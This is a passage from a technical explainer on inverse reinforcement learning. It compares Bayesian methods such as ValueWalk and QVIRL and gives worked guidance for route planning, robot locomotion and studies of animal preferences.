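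The study shows that planning inside the loop is feasible at this scale, but it did not test an adversarial method or behavioural cloning, so it does not show that planning produces better routes than every alternative. The trips also came from people using Google's navigation, whose suggestions had probably influenced their choices.

### A distribution over rewards

Most IRL methods return one reward even if others explain the demonstrations equally well. Bayesian IRL instead gives a probability distribution over rewards. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a prior $P(r)$, which describes how plausible each reward is before anyone sees the data, and update it with the demonstrations $\mathcal D$:

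$$P(r|\mathcal D)\ \propto\ P(r)\prod_{(s,a)\in\mathcal D}\frac{e^{\alpha Q_r^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\alpha Q_r^*(s,a')}}.$$

$Q_r^*$ is the ordinary optimal value under reward $r$, without an entropy bonus, and $\alpha$ measures how reliably the expert picks the best action. The result is called the posterior.

Suppose three candidate rewards for the flat have equal prior probabilities, with $\alpha=1$: 1 per kitchen step, the shaped version that gives 9 for entering the kitchen and −9 for leaving, and zero everywhere. The expert makes ten choices, all leading to the kitchen. Each choice has probability 0.71 under the first two rewards and 0.5 under the third, so the posterior probabilities are 49%, 49% and 1.5%.

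More demonstrations would rule out the zero reward, but only the prior can distinguish the original reward from its shaped version. For example, a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 for each entry makes the original reward 2.2 times as likely as the shaped one. The two rewards lead to different predictions if someone locks the kitchen door, and the posterior, unlike a single reward estimate, shows that the data cannot determine which reward is right.

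Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from the posterior by making many small random changes to a reward and accepting or rejecting each one. They need the optimal values for every proposed reward, so their method also has a nested loop. Reusing the previous policy saves some computation, but the amount needed still grows quickly with the number of states.

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) introduced ValueWalk, which reverses the original method's calculation by proposing values and computing the matching reward from them, much as IQ-Learn does. In a gridworld with 144 states, the original method took 246 seconds per effectively independent sample and ValueWalk took 0.77. At those rates, 1,000 samples would take almost three days with the original method and 13 minutes with ValueWalk.

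They also ran ValueWalk on a nine-state grid where the expert walked to a corner that ended the episode. The corner's true reward was 10, but the posterior for that reward also included mildly negative values. An expert might go there because the corner is good or because staying anywhere else is worse, and the demonstrations did not show which.

Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that Bayesian IRL had worked only in relatively simple environments. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) have since trained a Bayesian method, QVIRL, directly on the pixels of two Atari games. QVIRL fits an approximate joint distribution over the optimal values, which is faster than sampling. With 20 demonstrations, it scored 19.7 on Pong, compared with 20.0 for IQ-Learn and 19.1 for cloning. On Space Invaders, it scored 701, compared with 740 for IQ-Learn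 and 597 for cloning.

A useful posterior must also have the right width. On 100 random gridworlds, QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time. The 90% intervals of AVRIL, an earlier fast method, contained it only 52% of the time because AVRIL learns a single estimate of the values, which understates the uncertainty. The experts in this test chose actions exactly as the formula assumes, so the intervals may be less reliable for real people or animals.

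Using the uncertainty to act cautiously helped less. When QVIRL optimised for the worst 10% of plausible rewards, its score on those rewards rose only from 49.0 to 49.7, and its score on the true reward fell from 70.8 to 66.9. (Random behaviour scores 0 on the true reward and optimal behaviour 100.)

A full inner solve is easier to justify when you have a good model of the environment and a fast planner. Wanting a distribution over rewards is no longer a reason to use one, because ValueWalk and QVIRL both estimate that distribution without an inner solve.

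### When there is no model to solve

For walking, grasping and most other physical control tasks, each inner solve is a slow reinforcement-learning run that gives only an approximate solution. The nested loop therefore adds computation without providing the exact gradient that would justify it.

Fitting a model first does not fully remove the problem, because solving a wrong model exactly can still produce a wrong reward. Suppose a person takes short steps on a slippery floor and the model leaves out slipping. IRL may then fit the short steps with a reward for walking slowly, and a robot trained on that reward would walk slowly even on a dry floor.

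Joint training is usually the better choice for these tasks. If the reward itself matters, the user can move closer to a full solve by updating the policy more times for each reward update, which is the idea behind Ni and colleagues' f-IRL.

### Three worked choices

A delivery firm building a route planner has a map of one city with 100,000 road segments and 5,000 recorded trips of about 100 segments each. Maximum-entropy IRL with a full solve is the natural choice because the map supplies the dynamics and the firm wants a reward that works for any destination.

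The reward should be linear in a few features, such as travel time, road type and the number of turns. The trips cover each segment only five times on average, too few to learn a separate adjustment for each. If the solves are too slow, the firm can use RHIP with a horizon of about ten. The firm should test the routes on trips from later weeks and keep the rewards well below zero to avoid the infinite loss.

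Suppose a team wants to teach a robot with continuous motor commands to walk, and has a simulator and a few recordings of good walking. The simulator can simulate the robot's motion, but no planner can solve the control problem exactly. The team should try behavioural cloning first because it takes little effort. If the cloned robot falls after small disturbances, an adversarial method with a replay buffer, absorbing states and a tuned regulariser is a sensible next step.

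If the robot only has to walk, the team can keep the policy and discard the reward. If the reward must still work after the legs are changed, it should depend only on the state, and the maximum-likelihood method of Zeng and colleagues is a better starting point. The team should then freeze the reward and train a new policy on the altered body in simulation before relying on it. If all practice must happen on the physical robot, starting from a cloned policy and a cloned reward can save trials.

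In a study of animal or human preferences, the reward is the result, so estimating its uncertainty matters more than learning a good policy. For example, a researcher may want to know what mice value in a maze with 100 locations. ValueWalk suits a maze of this size and can represent a posterior of any shape. QVIRL is an alternative for larger problems.

The model assumes that the animal is not exploring and does not change its policy over time, so the recordings should start after the mice have learned the maze. The researcher should also repeat the analysis with different priors and values of $\alpha$. Doubling every reward and halving $\alpha$ leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the data cannot determine the scale of a mouse's rewards unless $\alpha$ is known.

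Changing the maze, for example by blocking a corridor, can help distinguish between rewards that predict the same behaviour in the original layout. The posterior can also help choose where to place the mouse next. In simulated gridworlds, QVIRL chose starting positions for new demonstrations almost as well as ValueWalk did. In a simulated spacecraft-landing task, it did much better than random selection.

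Free movement outside a maze is harder to analyse. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) models mice in both settings, but checks its recovered rewards only in discrete environments, because state values are intractable in continuous ones. Researchers can also ask human participants to compare outcomes directly. Gleave and Toyer point out that these comparisons can resolve ambiguities that demonstrations leave open, although they require more effort from the participants.
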